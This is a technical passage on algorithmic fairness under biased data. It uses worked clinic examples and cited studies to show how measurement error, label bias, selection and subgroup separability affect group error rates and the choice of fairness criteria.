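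Guerdan and colleagues build their framework around the same distinction, whether a decision can affect the outcome. When it can't, as in counting objects in a picture, they consider only error in measuring the outcome. When it can, they add four other faults: the effect of the decision itself, outcomes that are visible only after one decision, unrepresentative selection, and unrecorded factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

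The outcome a model should predict depends on its use. A school that offers tutoring to struggling students needs the risk of failure without tutoring, and a bank needs the risk of default if it grants the loan. Ordinary training on past records estimates neither risk, because the records mix people who received different decisions. According to Guerdan and colleagues, such training tends to understate the risk of the people an intervention would help most, since many of them received the intervention and did well.

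In a review of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of AI, 66 were designed on the assumption that the label was the true outcome, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. We can learn little from those experiments about lending, medicine or bail, where all three assumptions commonly fail.

In a companion paper, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) propose a method that corrects for measurement error, treatment effects and selection together. The method requires the error rates, b and c in the formula, which a developer with only the recorded labels doesn't know.

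## Unequal measurement of the inputs, and what they reveal about the group

A clinic can diagnose everyone correctly, leave nobody out of its file and still end up with a predictor that serves one group worse, because the test itself works less well on that group. Suppose the baseline clinic, where the two groups are exactly alike, uses an older machine for group 1, and the machine records a random half of that group's middle readings as low. Group 1's file then contains:

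| Recorded reading | People in group 1 | Ill | Well | Risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 650 | 140 | 510 | 0.215 | no |
| Middle | 150 | 90 | 60 | 0.6 | yes |
| High | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.9 | yes |
| All | 1,000 | 410 | 590 | 0.41 | 350 |

The best group-aware predictor returns 0.215 for a low reading in group 1, which is the correct risk for people in that group with that recorded reading. The clinic flags 350 people in group 1, including 270 of the 410 who are ill. The true positive rate is 0.659 in group 1 and 0.878 in group 0, and the false positive rate is 0.136 in group 1 and 0.237 in group 0. The clinic makes 220 mistakes in group 1 and 190 in group 0.

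Changing the threshold can't single out the missed patients, because the machine moved 90 ill people into the low readings, where they look the same as 560 others. A threshold below 0.215 would catch them only by flagging everybody in group 1. Flagging a random 64% of the group's low readings would raise the true positive rate to 0.878, but it would also raise the false positive rate to 0.691.

The loss shows up in the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well person, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. In the clinic it is 0.858 for group 0 and 0.780 for group 1.

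This is a presentation disparity, with the recorded reading as the collider. Illness is equally common in the two groups (0.41), but among people with a low reading the risk is 0.1 in group 0 and 0.215 in group 1. A predictor that uses the group therefore gives better scores than a group-blind one, which assigns 0.165 to everyone with a low reading, but in this example both flag the same people.

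### Errors that a model can undo

Some measurement errors lose no information. Suppose group 1's machine instead reads one level too low for everybody, so that high becomes middle, middle becomes low, and low becomes a new value, very low. Each true reading still has a different recorded value, so a group-aware predictor learns to assign a risk of 0.6 to a recorded low in group 1. The group's true positive rate is then 0.878 again.

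A group-blind predictor does badly on the same data. The people with low recorded readings include 500 from group 0, of whom 50 are ill, and 300 from group 1, of whom 180 are ill. They all score 0.288, so the clinic flags none of them, and group 1's true positive rate drops to 0.439. Adding the group to the inputs removes this harm, whereas it caused the harm with the faulty diagnoses of the previous section.

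An auditor who finds a gap needs to know whether the model ranks people badly within one group or ranks them well but applies an unsuitable shared threshold. Giving each group its own threshold removes the gap only in the second case. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examines this question in 13 public image encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers, using 702,206 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. It finds that the differences between groups arise at the shared threshold. However, it tests no remedy, and a shared threshold can produce a gap for reasons other than faulty equipment, such as a difference in prevalence.

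Real instruments are often both biased and imprecise. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, can show a normal value while the patient's oxygen is dangerously low. Doctors call this occult hypoxemia and detect it by testing arterial blood. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* cites a study of 10,000 patients by Sjoding and colleagues, in which Black patients were two to three times as likely as white patients to have low oxygen that the device missed. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry*, which covers general wards in American veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, found both greater bias and worse precision among Black patients. A model given the patient's group could correct a constant bias but not poor precision, which is why a normal reading gave less assurance about a later normal reading in Black patients than in white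 ones.

### Later scans, missing tests and equal noise

A missing input causes the same kind of harm. If a random half of group 1 never takes the test, the best prediction for them is the group's average risk of 0.41. This is below the threshold, so the clinic flags none of them, and group 1's true positive rate is 0.439.

Elgebaly, Fournel and colleagues searched a fetal ultrasound model's errors for subgroups without defining the subgroups in advance. In *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), they report that the subgroups with high error shared extreme values of pixel spacing and of the time between scan and delivery. Operators can change the pixel spacing, but much of the error at long delays comes from the difficulty of predicting far ahead, since even a formula based on body measurements predicted worse as the delay grew. If one group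 tended to be scanned earlier in pregnancy, an auditor could easily mistake the effect of the delay for an effect of the group.

An input can also record too much. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* describes factory workers whom managers watch more closely than others. The managers therefore see more of these workers' mistakes, which then seems to justify watching them even more closely.

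A measurement error that affects both groups at the same rate can still make group membership informative. In the covariate-shift clinic, group 1 has lower readings overall, but a given reading means the same risk in both groups, so knowing the group adds nothing once the reading is known. Suppose the machine now records half of the middle readings in each group as low. A recorded low then means a risk of 0.215 in group 0 and 0.163 in group 1, because a larger share of group 0's recorded lows are really middle readings.

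Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, work this out for linear regression. They assume unlimited data, correct targets and random noise that is the same for everybody. If a predictor sees z + u, where z is the true feature and u the noise, and the target is β times z plus a constant, the estimated slope is

β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

which is always flatter than the true slope. Predictions move towards the overall average, so the model underestimates a group whose average is high and overestimates a group whose average is low. In their example the target equals z, the larger group averages 1 and the smaller group averages 4. The slope comes out at 8/11, so the smaller group gets an average prediction of 3.45 and the larger group 1.27.

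Adding the group as an input brings both averages back to 4 and 1, but two people with the same true feature now get different predictions because they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets. The noise widened the gaps in data on school grades and on crime in American communities, where the groups differ, but not in data on law students, where the groups have similar averages and spreads.

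### Bad records, good measurements

Sometimes only the old records are badly measured, and new people are measured properly. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) models a firm that has such records. If the errors make one group's scores look like weaker evidence of merit than they are, the firm sets that group's threshold too high and loses money. Its decisions about the other group stay the same.

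When the firm imposes a fairness criterion on the faulty records, whether the criterion also holds in reality depends on what the error leaves intact. Suppose some qualified members of the disadvantaged group are wrongly labelled unqualified. The scores of those still labelled qualified have the same distribution as before, so a rule that equalises true positive rates on the records also equalises them in reality. Demographic parity also holds in reality, but equal false positive rates do not. In a simulation where the labels were right but the scores of the group's qualified members were too low, equal false positive rates held and the other two criteria failed. If the error affects everyone's scores, none of the three holds in general.

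The paper gives a uniform understatement of one group's scores as an example of errors that raise the threshold, which seems to be a mistake. In the clinic where the machine read one level too low, a recorded low in group 1 was stronger evidence of illness than it looked. A group-aware model trained on those records would have too low a threshold for group 1 once the clinic bought a better machine, and would flag people in that group whose readings really were low.

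### Natural differences and man-made ones

The table at the start of this section could also arise with a perfect machine, if the disease produced fainter signs in some members of group 1. The graph would be the same too, with arrows from the group and the disease to the reading.

Jones and colleagues illustrate this with breast density in men and women and with the two districts' ultrasound referrals. They call a causal path from the group to the label fair if it carries information that should inform predictions, and unfair if a model should ignore that information. As a rough guide, they suggest asking whether the path would still exist in an unbiased setting where the model would be used. Differences in breast density would persist, but a district's referral policy might not.

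If the path is fair, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training, possibly with group membership as an input. Error rates may still differ between groups, as in the presentation shift that Pfohl and colleagues study, so gaps in performance are weak evidence against the model. If the path is unfair, Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except collecting better data.

If the machine is at fault, replacing it raises group 1's true positive rate to 0.878. If the disease is naturally harder to see in that group, a new machine of the same type won't help, and the clinic needs a different test. Researchers could trace the oximeter problem to the device only because they also had arterial blood measurements from the same patients. Few image datasets include a comparable second measurement.

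The record of group membership can be wrong too. Suppose an auditor of the clinic with the older machine has the wrong group recorded for a random 10% of the patients in each group. The actual gap in true positive rates is 0.220, but the auditor measures 0.176. With 30% wrong the auditor measures 0.088, and with half wrong the auditor measures no gap. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) analyses the general case, where errors in the record need not be random, and finds that the distortion depends on correlations in the data as well as on the record's accuracy. The problem is common, since companies often have no data on race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that estimates each member's race or ethnicity as a set of probabilities and uses these to measure fairness. Wrong records also weaken training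 methods that use group membership. *FairSplit* (2026) tests one such method on photographs of faces, where ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 percentage points between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The method cut the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the group records were missing, but when 30% were wrong the gap was 53.1 points.

### What the inputs reveal

A device that works differently on different groups also produces readings that carry information about the group. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients, using 844 Black and 844 white patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.72 with pulse oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, and fell to 0.60 when measurements from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. The instrument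 made little difference for blood pressure, where the AUC was 0.64 with an arm cuff and 0.63 with an arterial line.

Images reveal far more about the group, often in ways nobody can explain. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models recognised a patient's race from a mammogram with an AUC of 0.81. A model using only breast density reached 0.54, and one using density and age reached 0.61.

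The accuracy with which a model can predict group membership from the inputs is called subgroup separability. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, show why it matters using the law of total probability, which gives the weighted average that a group-blind predictor returns:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

The term p(y | x, a) is the rule that fits group a's records, including any bias in them, and p(a | x) is the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to group a. A group-blind model can therefore apply a group's biased rule only as far as the inputs reveal the group. Jones and Glocker describe the two extremes. If the inputs identify the group with certainty, only one term of the sum remains and each group gets its own rule. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, p(a | x) is the group's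 share of the data and everybody gets the same mixture of rules.

The clinic whose doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases shows what happens in between. A middle reading has a recorded risk of 0.6 in group 0 and, by the label-noise formula, 0.45 in group 1. If q is the probability that a middle reader belongs to group 1, the predictor returns

0.6 (1 − q) + 0.45 q = 0.6 − 0.15 q

With equal groups and no other information, q is 0.5, the score is 0.525 and the clinic flags middle readers in both groups. The score falls below 0.5 once q exceeds two thirds.

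Suppose the file also contains some trace of the group, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and that it points to the right group for a certain share of people in each. (For a two-valued clue like this, that share is also the AUC.)

| Share for whom the trace is right | Score of a middle reader whose trace points to group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 |
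|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 60% | 0.510 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 70% | 0.495 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| 80% | 0.480 | 0.790 | 0.527 |
| 90% | 0.465 | 0.834 | 0.483 |
| 100% | 0.450 | 0.878 | 0.439 |

A weak trace of group membership does no harm because it does not push anyone's score across the threshold. Once the trace is strong enough to do so, strengthening it further harms group 1 more and group 0 less. Group 0 is harmed because the model mistakes some of its members for members of group 1.

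Unequal group sizes can do the same damage as a trace. If the inputs carry no information about the group but group 1 makes up more than two thirds of the data, q exceeds two thirds for everybody. The clinic then flags no middle readers, and the true positive rate is 0.439 in both groups. Demographic parity and equal error rates hold exactly, but the clinic misses 230 of every 410 ill people. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker warn that group fairness metrics may not detect bias when separability is low, and this is an extreme case of that problem.

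### Mislabelling a quarter of one group's cases

In 2023 Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested the idea on five medical image datasets, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They first trained networks to predict the group from the image:

| Type of image | Attribute | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | sex | 0.642 |
| Retinal photographs | age | 0.812 |
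| Skin images | sex | 0.723 |
| Skin images | age | 0.803 |
| Skin images | skin type | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | age | 0.920 and 0.930 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | race | 0.936 and 0.951 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | sex | 0.980 and 0.986 |

Next they took a random 25% of the ill people in one group and relabelled them as healthy in the training data. For each combination they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on unaltered labels. Wherever separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The other group had a significant loss only for sex in one of the X-ray datasets, where separability was highest. They think the network learned separate rules for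 men and women there, so it had fewer examples to learn each rule from.

To check whether the networks had picked up information about group membership, they also froze each trained network and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. In networks trained on the altered labels, the internal features revealed more about the group when the images did. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship.

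The comparison across datasets is hard to interpret because all the results above 0.9 come from chest X-rays. In the mislabelled groups, 63% to 94% of the X-rays show disease, compared with 10% to 30% of the skin and retinal images. A classifier that reproduced every wrong label would lose 16 to 24 percentage points of accuracy on the X-rays but only 3 to 8 on the others. Some of the pattern could therefore be due to how common disease is in each dataset rather than to separability.

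Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* by using the same images throughout. Their network classifies breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not dense. The images come from three makers of scanner, and a network can tell the makers apart perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they sorted the images at random into three artificial groups, which no network could tell apart (AUC 0.50). Then, in one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories as not dense.

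When the mislabelled group was artificial, the network's internal features shifted for all three groups alike. When it was one of the two smaller scanner makers, the shift stayed mostly within that maker's images. This is what the formula predicts. When the mislabelled group was Hologic, which made the scanners for 89% of the images, the features shifted for all three makers, though the network could in principle have learned a separate rule for each. The formula describes a perfect predictor, whereas this network had few examples from the smaller makers and seems to have applied the rule it learned for Hologic to them.

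The effect on patients depended on how the researchers chose the threshold. They set it so that the model would flag 10% of the images labelled not dense in a separate validation set, once using correct validation labels and once using biased ones. The table gives the true positive rates, measured against correct labels.

| Mislabelled maker | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
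| None | correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| GE (8.3%) | correct | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| Hologic (89.0%) | correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic (89.0%) | biased | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, the threshold followed the shift in Hologic's scores and performance barely fell. With biased labels, many dense images counted as false alarms, which pushed the threshold up. Similarly, the artificial groups' true positive rates stayed at about 0.91 with correct validation labels but fell to about 0.83 in all three groups with biased ones. A small set of carefully checked labels can therefore repair much of the damage if the bias affects nearly everyone, but not if it affects a small, separable group.

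Separability also depends partly on the labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study networks that outline objects in an image. In one experiment they shrank the outlines for some of the women in a set of 30,000 face photographs and left the men's unchanged. This label bias made the groups easier to tell apart in the network's internal features. This fits the 2023 result, since encoding the group can help a network reproduce different labelling habits for the two groups.

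### Label bias and group-revealing inputs in tables

Most decisions about credit, jobs or bail rely on tabular data, not images. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. By "proxies" they mean inputs that reveal the group, not the proxy labels of the previous section. They measured proxy strength as the AUC of a model that predicts the group from the other inputs, which is the same measure as subgroup separability. They then either flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative or removed some of the group's members from the training data, and always tested on the original data.

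The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, averaged over ten runs:

| Task and attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Original data | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
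| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Census income, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), ethnicity | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Flipping every positive label widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47 where the AUC was above 0.9, and by no more than 0.19 elsewhere. The number of wrong labels doesn't explain this. In the COMPAS data, flipping all the positives changed about 19% of the labels, but the gap barely changed. In the census data on income and sex, it changed less than 4% of the labels, and the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.55. Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs that revealed the most about the group from the census data, one at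 a time, and label bias widened the gap less with each removal.

A small gap can understate the harm, though, as it does on the credit, COMPAS and employment data, where the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well. The clinic that flags no middle readers in either group is a similar case.

More surprisingly, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data hardly changed any gap. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases, X-rays by sex and income by sex. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, in six of the eight cases leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. This last result needs some caution because the improvement was larger than its standard deviation across runs only for income by marital status (0.13 versus 0.06).

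The clinic example shows that more data from a group helps when its inputs relate to the outcome differently than in the other group and its labels are sound. In the baseline, a model trained on group 0 alone learns risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which are also right for group 1, so group 1's records are not needed. If doctors have missed a quarter of group 1's cases and the inputs reveal the group, including group 1's records lowers its true positive rate from 0.878 to 0.439. But if group 1's machine reads one level too low, a model trained on group 0 alone has a true positive rate of only 0.439 for group 1, and adding correctly labelled records from group 1 raises it to 0.878, provided the inputs reveal the group.

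*When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) supports the first half of this. It measures the distance between groups in a network's internal features among people with the same outcome, which amounts to looking for a presentation disparity inside the network. Where the groups were nearly indistinguishable, changing their shares of the training data had little effect on accuracy, and across three datasets the effect grew with the distance. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend prioritizing testing over training when good data from disadvantaged groups is scarce.

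Ceccon and colleagues also propose the Data Bias Profile, a summary of a dataset's faults that needs no unbiased test data. It consists of the difference between the groups' shares of the data, the AUC for predicting the group, and a "separation difference" meant to detect label bias. The separation difference is the average of two differences in how well a trained model ranks positives above negatives. The first is between its ranking within one group and its ranking within the other. The second is between its ranking of the first group's positives above the second's negatives and its ranking of the second group's positives above the first's negatives. When the researchers injected each bias in turn, the matching number rose and the others stayed roughly flat, except that the separation difference hardly responded to label bias in the COMPAS data.

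Ceccon and colleagues did not test errors in the inputs, which can make the separation difference misleading. For the clinic with the older machine, it is 0.106 for a group-blind model, although every label is correct. For the clinic whose doctors missed a quarter of group 1's cases, it is also 0.106 if the inputs fully reveal the group, but zero if they reveal nothing about it. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups naturally differ. They offer the profile as a prototype for comparing datasets and give no cut-off for how much bias is too much.

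## Testing on data with the bias and on data without it

The clinic whose doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases has two candidate rules for that group. It can flag only high readings, as the best group-aware predictor does, or flag both middle and high readings, as it does in group 0. A developer would normally set aside part of the file and count how often each rule agrees with the recorded labels. In group 1, flagging only high readings agrees with 76.3% of the recorded labels, and flagging both agrees with 73.3%. But flagging both matches the true outcome for 81.0% of the group, compared with 75.0% for flagging only high readings.

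The rules disagree only about the 300 middle readers. Of these, 180 are ill, but the file records only 135 as ill. That is fewer than half, so the rule that does not flag them scores higher on the file, and a larger test set from the same records would show the same result with more confidence. The test also makes the better rule, which flags them, look less fair. Group 0's accuracy is 81.0% under either rule, so flagging group 1's middle readers seems to widen the accuracy gap between the groups from about 5 points to about 8, when it actually closes a gap of 6 points.

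The same reversal happens with the other faults in the clinic examples. For group 1, the table compares the accuracy of a rule fitted to that group's faulty records with the accuracy of the rule that group 0's records support.

| Fault in group 1's records | Fitted rule, tested with the fault | Fitted rule, tested without it | Group 0's rule, tested with the fault | Group 0's rule, tested without it |
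|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of cases undiagnosed | 76.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| Half of the ill patients missing | 83.0% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| Machine reads one level too low | 81.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% |

The drop to 41.0% happens because the fitted rule flags everyone in group 1 once the clinic buys a better machine.

### Three aims

Jones and colleagues (2024) sort research on group fairness into three streams. Some researchers want a chosen statistic, such as the flag rate or the true positive rate, to be equal across groups, and accept some loss of accuracy to get it. Others want the best performance for every group on test data from the same distribution as the training data. A third group regards the training data as biased and wants the best performance on data without the bias.

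In the clinic with missed diagnoses, more than one rule gives equality between the groups. Flagging only high readings in both groups gives equal flag rates and equal error rates on the true outcomes, but it misses 230 of every 410 ill people in each group. Flagging middle and high readings in both groups also makes these rates equal, and it misses 50 of every 410. Researchers call it levelling down when a method achieves equality by making some or all groups worse off, and Jones and colleagues consider it likely to be unacceptable in medicine.

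Someone who wants the best performance in distribution would flag only high readings in group 1, assuming that the labels are right and that future patients will resemble the recorded ones. Most benchmarks build in both assumptions because researchers create the test set by randomly splitting one dataset. Someone who wants the best performance on unbiased data would also flag middle readings, but has to assume what the bias is and that it will be absent where the clinic uses the model.

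Papers often don't state their aim and use methods designed for a different one, which helps to explain why a method can do well on one benchmark and worse than ordinary training on another. For example, hiding group membership from a model cannot improve the best achievable accuracy when the test data have the same bias as the training data.

### Fair and unfair paths

The third aim needs a definition of data without the bias. Jones and colleagues base theirs on their distinction between fair and unfair causal paths. *No Fair Lunch* defines a fair model as one that classifies perfectly on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, with all unfair paths removed. When the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, as they do in the clinic, no model can be expected to classify perfectly, so a workable definition of a fair model is the one that performs best on that dataset.

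The idea of disallowed paths is older. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on the outcome along certain paths. An employer should not let gender influence a hiring decision directly, but may consider qualifications that matter for the job even if they are correlated with gender. The direct effect is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

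where Y is the hiring decision, M the applicant's qualifications, a′ the applicant's actual gender and a the other one. For women, it is the hiring rate if the employer treated them as men while their qualifications stayed as they are, minus their actual hiring rate.

They also show why comparing hiring rates is not enough. In their invented example, an employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without, which looks even-handed. But nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, whom this employer prefers. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

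A dataset can contain a fair and an unfair path at the same time. In the covariate-shift clinic, group 1 has lower readings on the whole. If the doctors also miss a quarter of group 1's cases, the file records the disease in 41% of group 0 and 21% of group 1. If only the labelling path is unfair, the target dataset has correct diagnoses but keeps the difference in readings, and the gap in disease rates is 13 percentage points. If the difference in readings is unfair too, the target dataset has no gap.

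Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) study this stricter target in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. In their "fictitious and normatively desired" world, the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome by any path. Scores and outcomes are then jointly independent of the group, so demographic parity, equal error rates and equal calibration all hold. The conflict between fairness and accuracy also disappears, because a model that ignores group differences is the most accurate in a world without them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* likewise calls that conflict illusory once we recognise that the recorded ground truth is biased.

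Leininger and colleagues adjusted simulated credit data to approximate the fair world and found that enforcing fairness then did not reduce predictive performance. They found the same in American mortgage records. The simulation is better evidence because they could compare the adjusted data with the true fair world. This comparison matters because any adjustment that makes the groups look alike will remove the trade-off between fairness and performance, even if it does not reproduce the fair world.

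Choosing the wrong world can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the covariate-shift clinic, whose diagnoses are correct, decides that group 1's lower readings are unfair and replaces each one with the reading of the person at the same rank in group 0. It would then treat 200 of group 1's low readers as middle readers and flag them, although their real risk is 0.1. Mistakes in group 1 would double, from 160 to 320 per 1,000 people. Leininger and colleagues justify the strict version by presuming that past discrimination and faulty data collection explain all the differences in how common the outcome is. They also allow a version that keeps some paths as admissible.

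### Who decides, and where the target data come from

The most serious objection to this approach is that someone has to decide which paths are unfair, and that decision cannot be derived from data. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a university admissions committee that accepts an effect of race on admission through college preparation but rejects one through test scores, because the scores may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the tests. Another committee could disagree. Nabi and Shpitser point out that an effect of gender on hiring through a physical fitness test may be legitimate for construction work but discriminatory for accounting.

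People who agree on the ethics may still disagree about the facts. The clinic that is missing half of group 1's ill patients has the same data as the label-shift clinic, so flagging only high readings scores 83.0% in both. That score is the right guide in the label-shift clinic, but relying on it in the other clinic means missing ill people.

The target data may also not exist. Jones and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that researchers rarely know all the biases in a dataset, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it. Researchers therefore usually add a known bias to real data and treat the original version as unbiased, although it may have faults of its own. A key difficulty, according to *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), is that the people a model will assess, such as new job applicants, come from the "unfair world", so a developer must translate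 their records before applying a model of the fair one.

Proponents answer that every method makes such assumptions, openly or not. Choosing a model by its results on a random split amounts to assuming that every causal path is fair. Jones and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions at the start in a causal graph, and will probably need a medical ethicist to judge which paths are fair.

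This answer shows that ordinary testing isn't neutral, but it doesn't supply the missing data. How serious that lack is depends on the fault. A clinic with faulty labels can rediagnose a sample of patients, and a clinic with missing patients can invite a random sample of the district. Neither sample has to be large enough for training. The two rules for group 1 differ only over middle readers, 60% of whom are ill, and if the clinic correctly diagnosed a random 100 of them, there would be about a 97% chance of finding that more than half were ill. When the unfair path is a real difference in health that injustice produced, no such sample exists, because no patients live in a world where the injustice didn't happen.

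### Which criteria carry over to other data

A predictor that passes a fairness test on one dataset may fail it on another. Whether it does depends on what differs between the two. Let E be the environment, for example 0 for the training records and 1 for the place where the clinic will use the model, and let V be the model's inputs. For a fixed predictor:

- the chance of a mistake at given inputs stays the same if Y ⊥ E | V;
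- each group's flag rate stays the same if V ⊥ E | A;
- each group's true and false positive rates stay the same if V ⊥ E | {Y, A}.

The predictor flags people based only on their inputs, so if a group's inputs have the same distribution in the data with the bias and the data without it, the predictor flags the same share of that group in both. Likewise, if the inputs of group members with a given outcome have the same distribution in both, the predictor's error rate for those members is the same in both.

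A biased file and the population behind it are also two environments, so we can use these conditions to tell which criterion a good rule should meet in a biased file. We start from the baseline clinic, where flagging middle and high readings treats the two groups identically, and introduce one fault at a time into group 1's records without changing the rule.

| Records | Flag rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
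|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (no fault) | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.237 | 0.72 |
| Group 1, a quarter of cases undiagnosed | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.332 | 0.54 |
| Group 1, half of the ill patients missing | 0.403 | 0.878 | 0.237 | 0.56 |
| Group 1, half of the low readers missing | 0.667 | 0.935 | 0.384 | 0.72 |

Missed diagnoses don't change anyone's readings, so demographic parity still holds, but the other criteria fail. Losing ill patients at random doesn't change the distribution of readings among ill people or among well people, so only equal error rates hold. Losing patients with low readings doesn't change the risk at each reading, so the scores remain equally calibrated, but the other criteria fail. An auditor who tested any of these datasets with a criterion that fails there would reject a rule that is fair in the population.

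Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch prove a general version of this in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Their standard is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group. Such a predictor can use only the part of the inputs that the group doesn't influence. Call that part X′. Each kind of fault links X′ to the group in a different way:

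- **Measurement error in the label.** The path is X′ → Z → Y ← A. The recorded label is a collider, so X′ is independent of A, and counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity.
- **Selection on the label.** The path is X′ → Y → S ← A or, if the outcome causes the inputs, X′ ← Y → S ← A. The selected data leave it open, but conditioning on Y closes it, which gives equal error rates.
- **Selection on the predictors.** The path from outcome to group is Y ← X′ → S ← A. Conditioning on X′ closes it, which gives equal calibration.

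Anthis and Veitch also prove that in the two selection cases, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is the most accurate of all predictors on unbiased data. With selection on the label, this result also requires the outcome to be equally common in both datasets. They have no such result for measurement error, because the training data never contain the true outcome.

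The experiment introduced each fault into census income records with a simulated sensitive attribute. The counterfactually fair predictor averages the group-aware scores a person would get as a member of each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In the clinic missing half of group 1's ill patients, it would give a person with a middle reading a score of 0.514 and flag them in either group.

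| Fault | Ordinary model, biased test data | Fair predictor, biased test data | Ordinary model, unbiased test data | Fair predictor, unbiased test data | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

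The order of the two predictors reverses for measurement error and for selection on the label, as in the clinic. After measurement error, though, the fair predictor still performs much worse than a model trained on correct labels, because choosing the right criterion doesn't restore the information lost through the wrong labels.

The matching has a narrow scope. Anthis and Veitch assume that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", which rules out real differences between groups in how common the disease is, and that no two effects cancel exactly. They also leave open what it would mean for a particular person to have had a different race. The developer must also know the graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) restates the finding that the appropriate criterion depends on the graph, and observes that even adaptive methods take the graph as an input.

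### When an outcome becomes more or less common in one group

Shifts can also happen after a sound model has been trained on sound data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while the signs of illness stay the same, so P(X | Y, A) stays fixed while P(Y = 1 | A) changes. This is the third condition in the list above, so a fixed classifier keeps its error rates in every group, and if those rates were equal before the shift, they remain equal.

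Other criteria drift. If π is the prevalence in a group, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates there,

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

precision = π × TPR / flag rate

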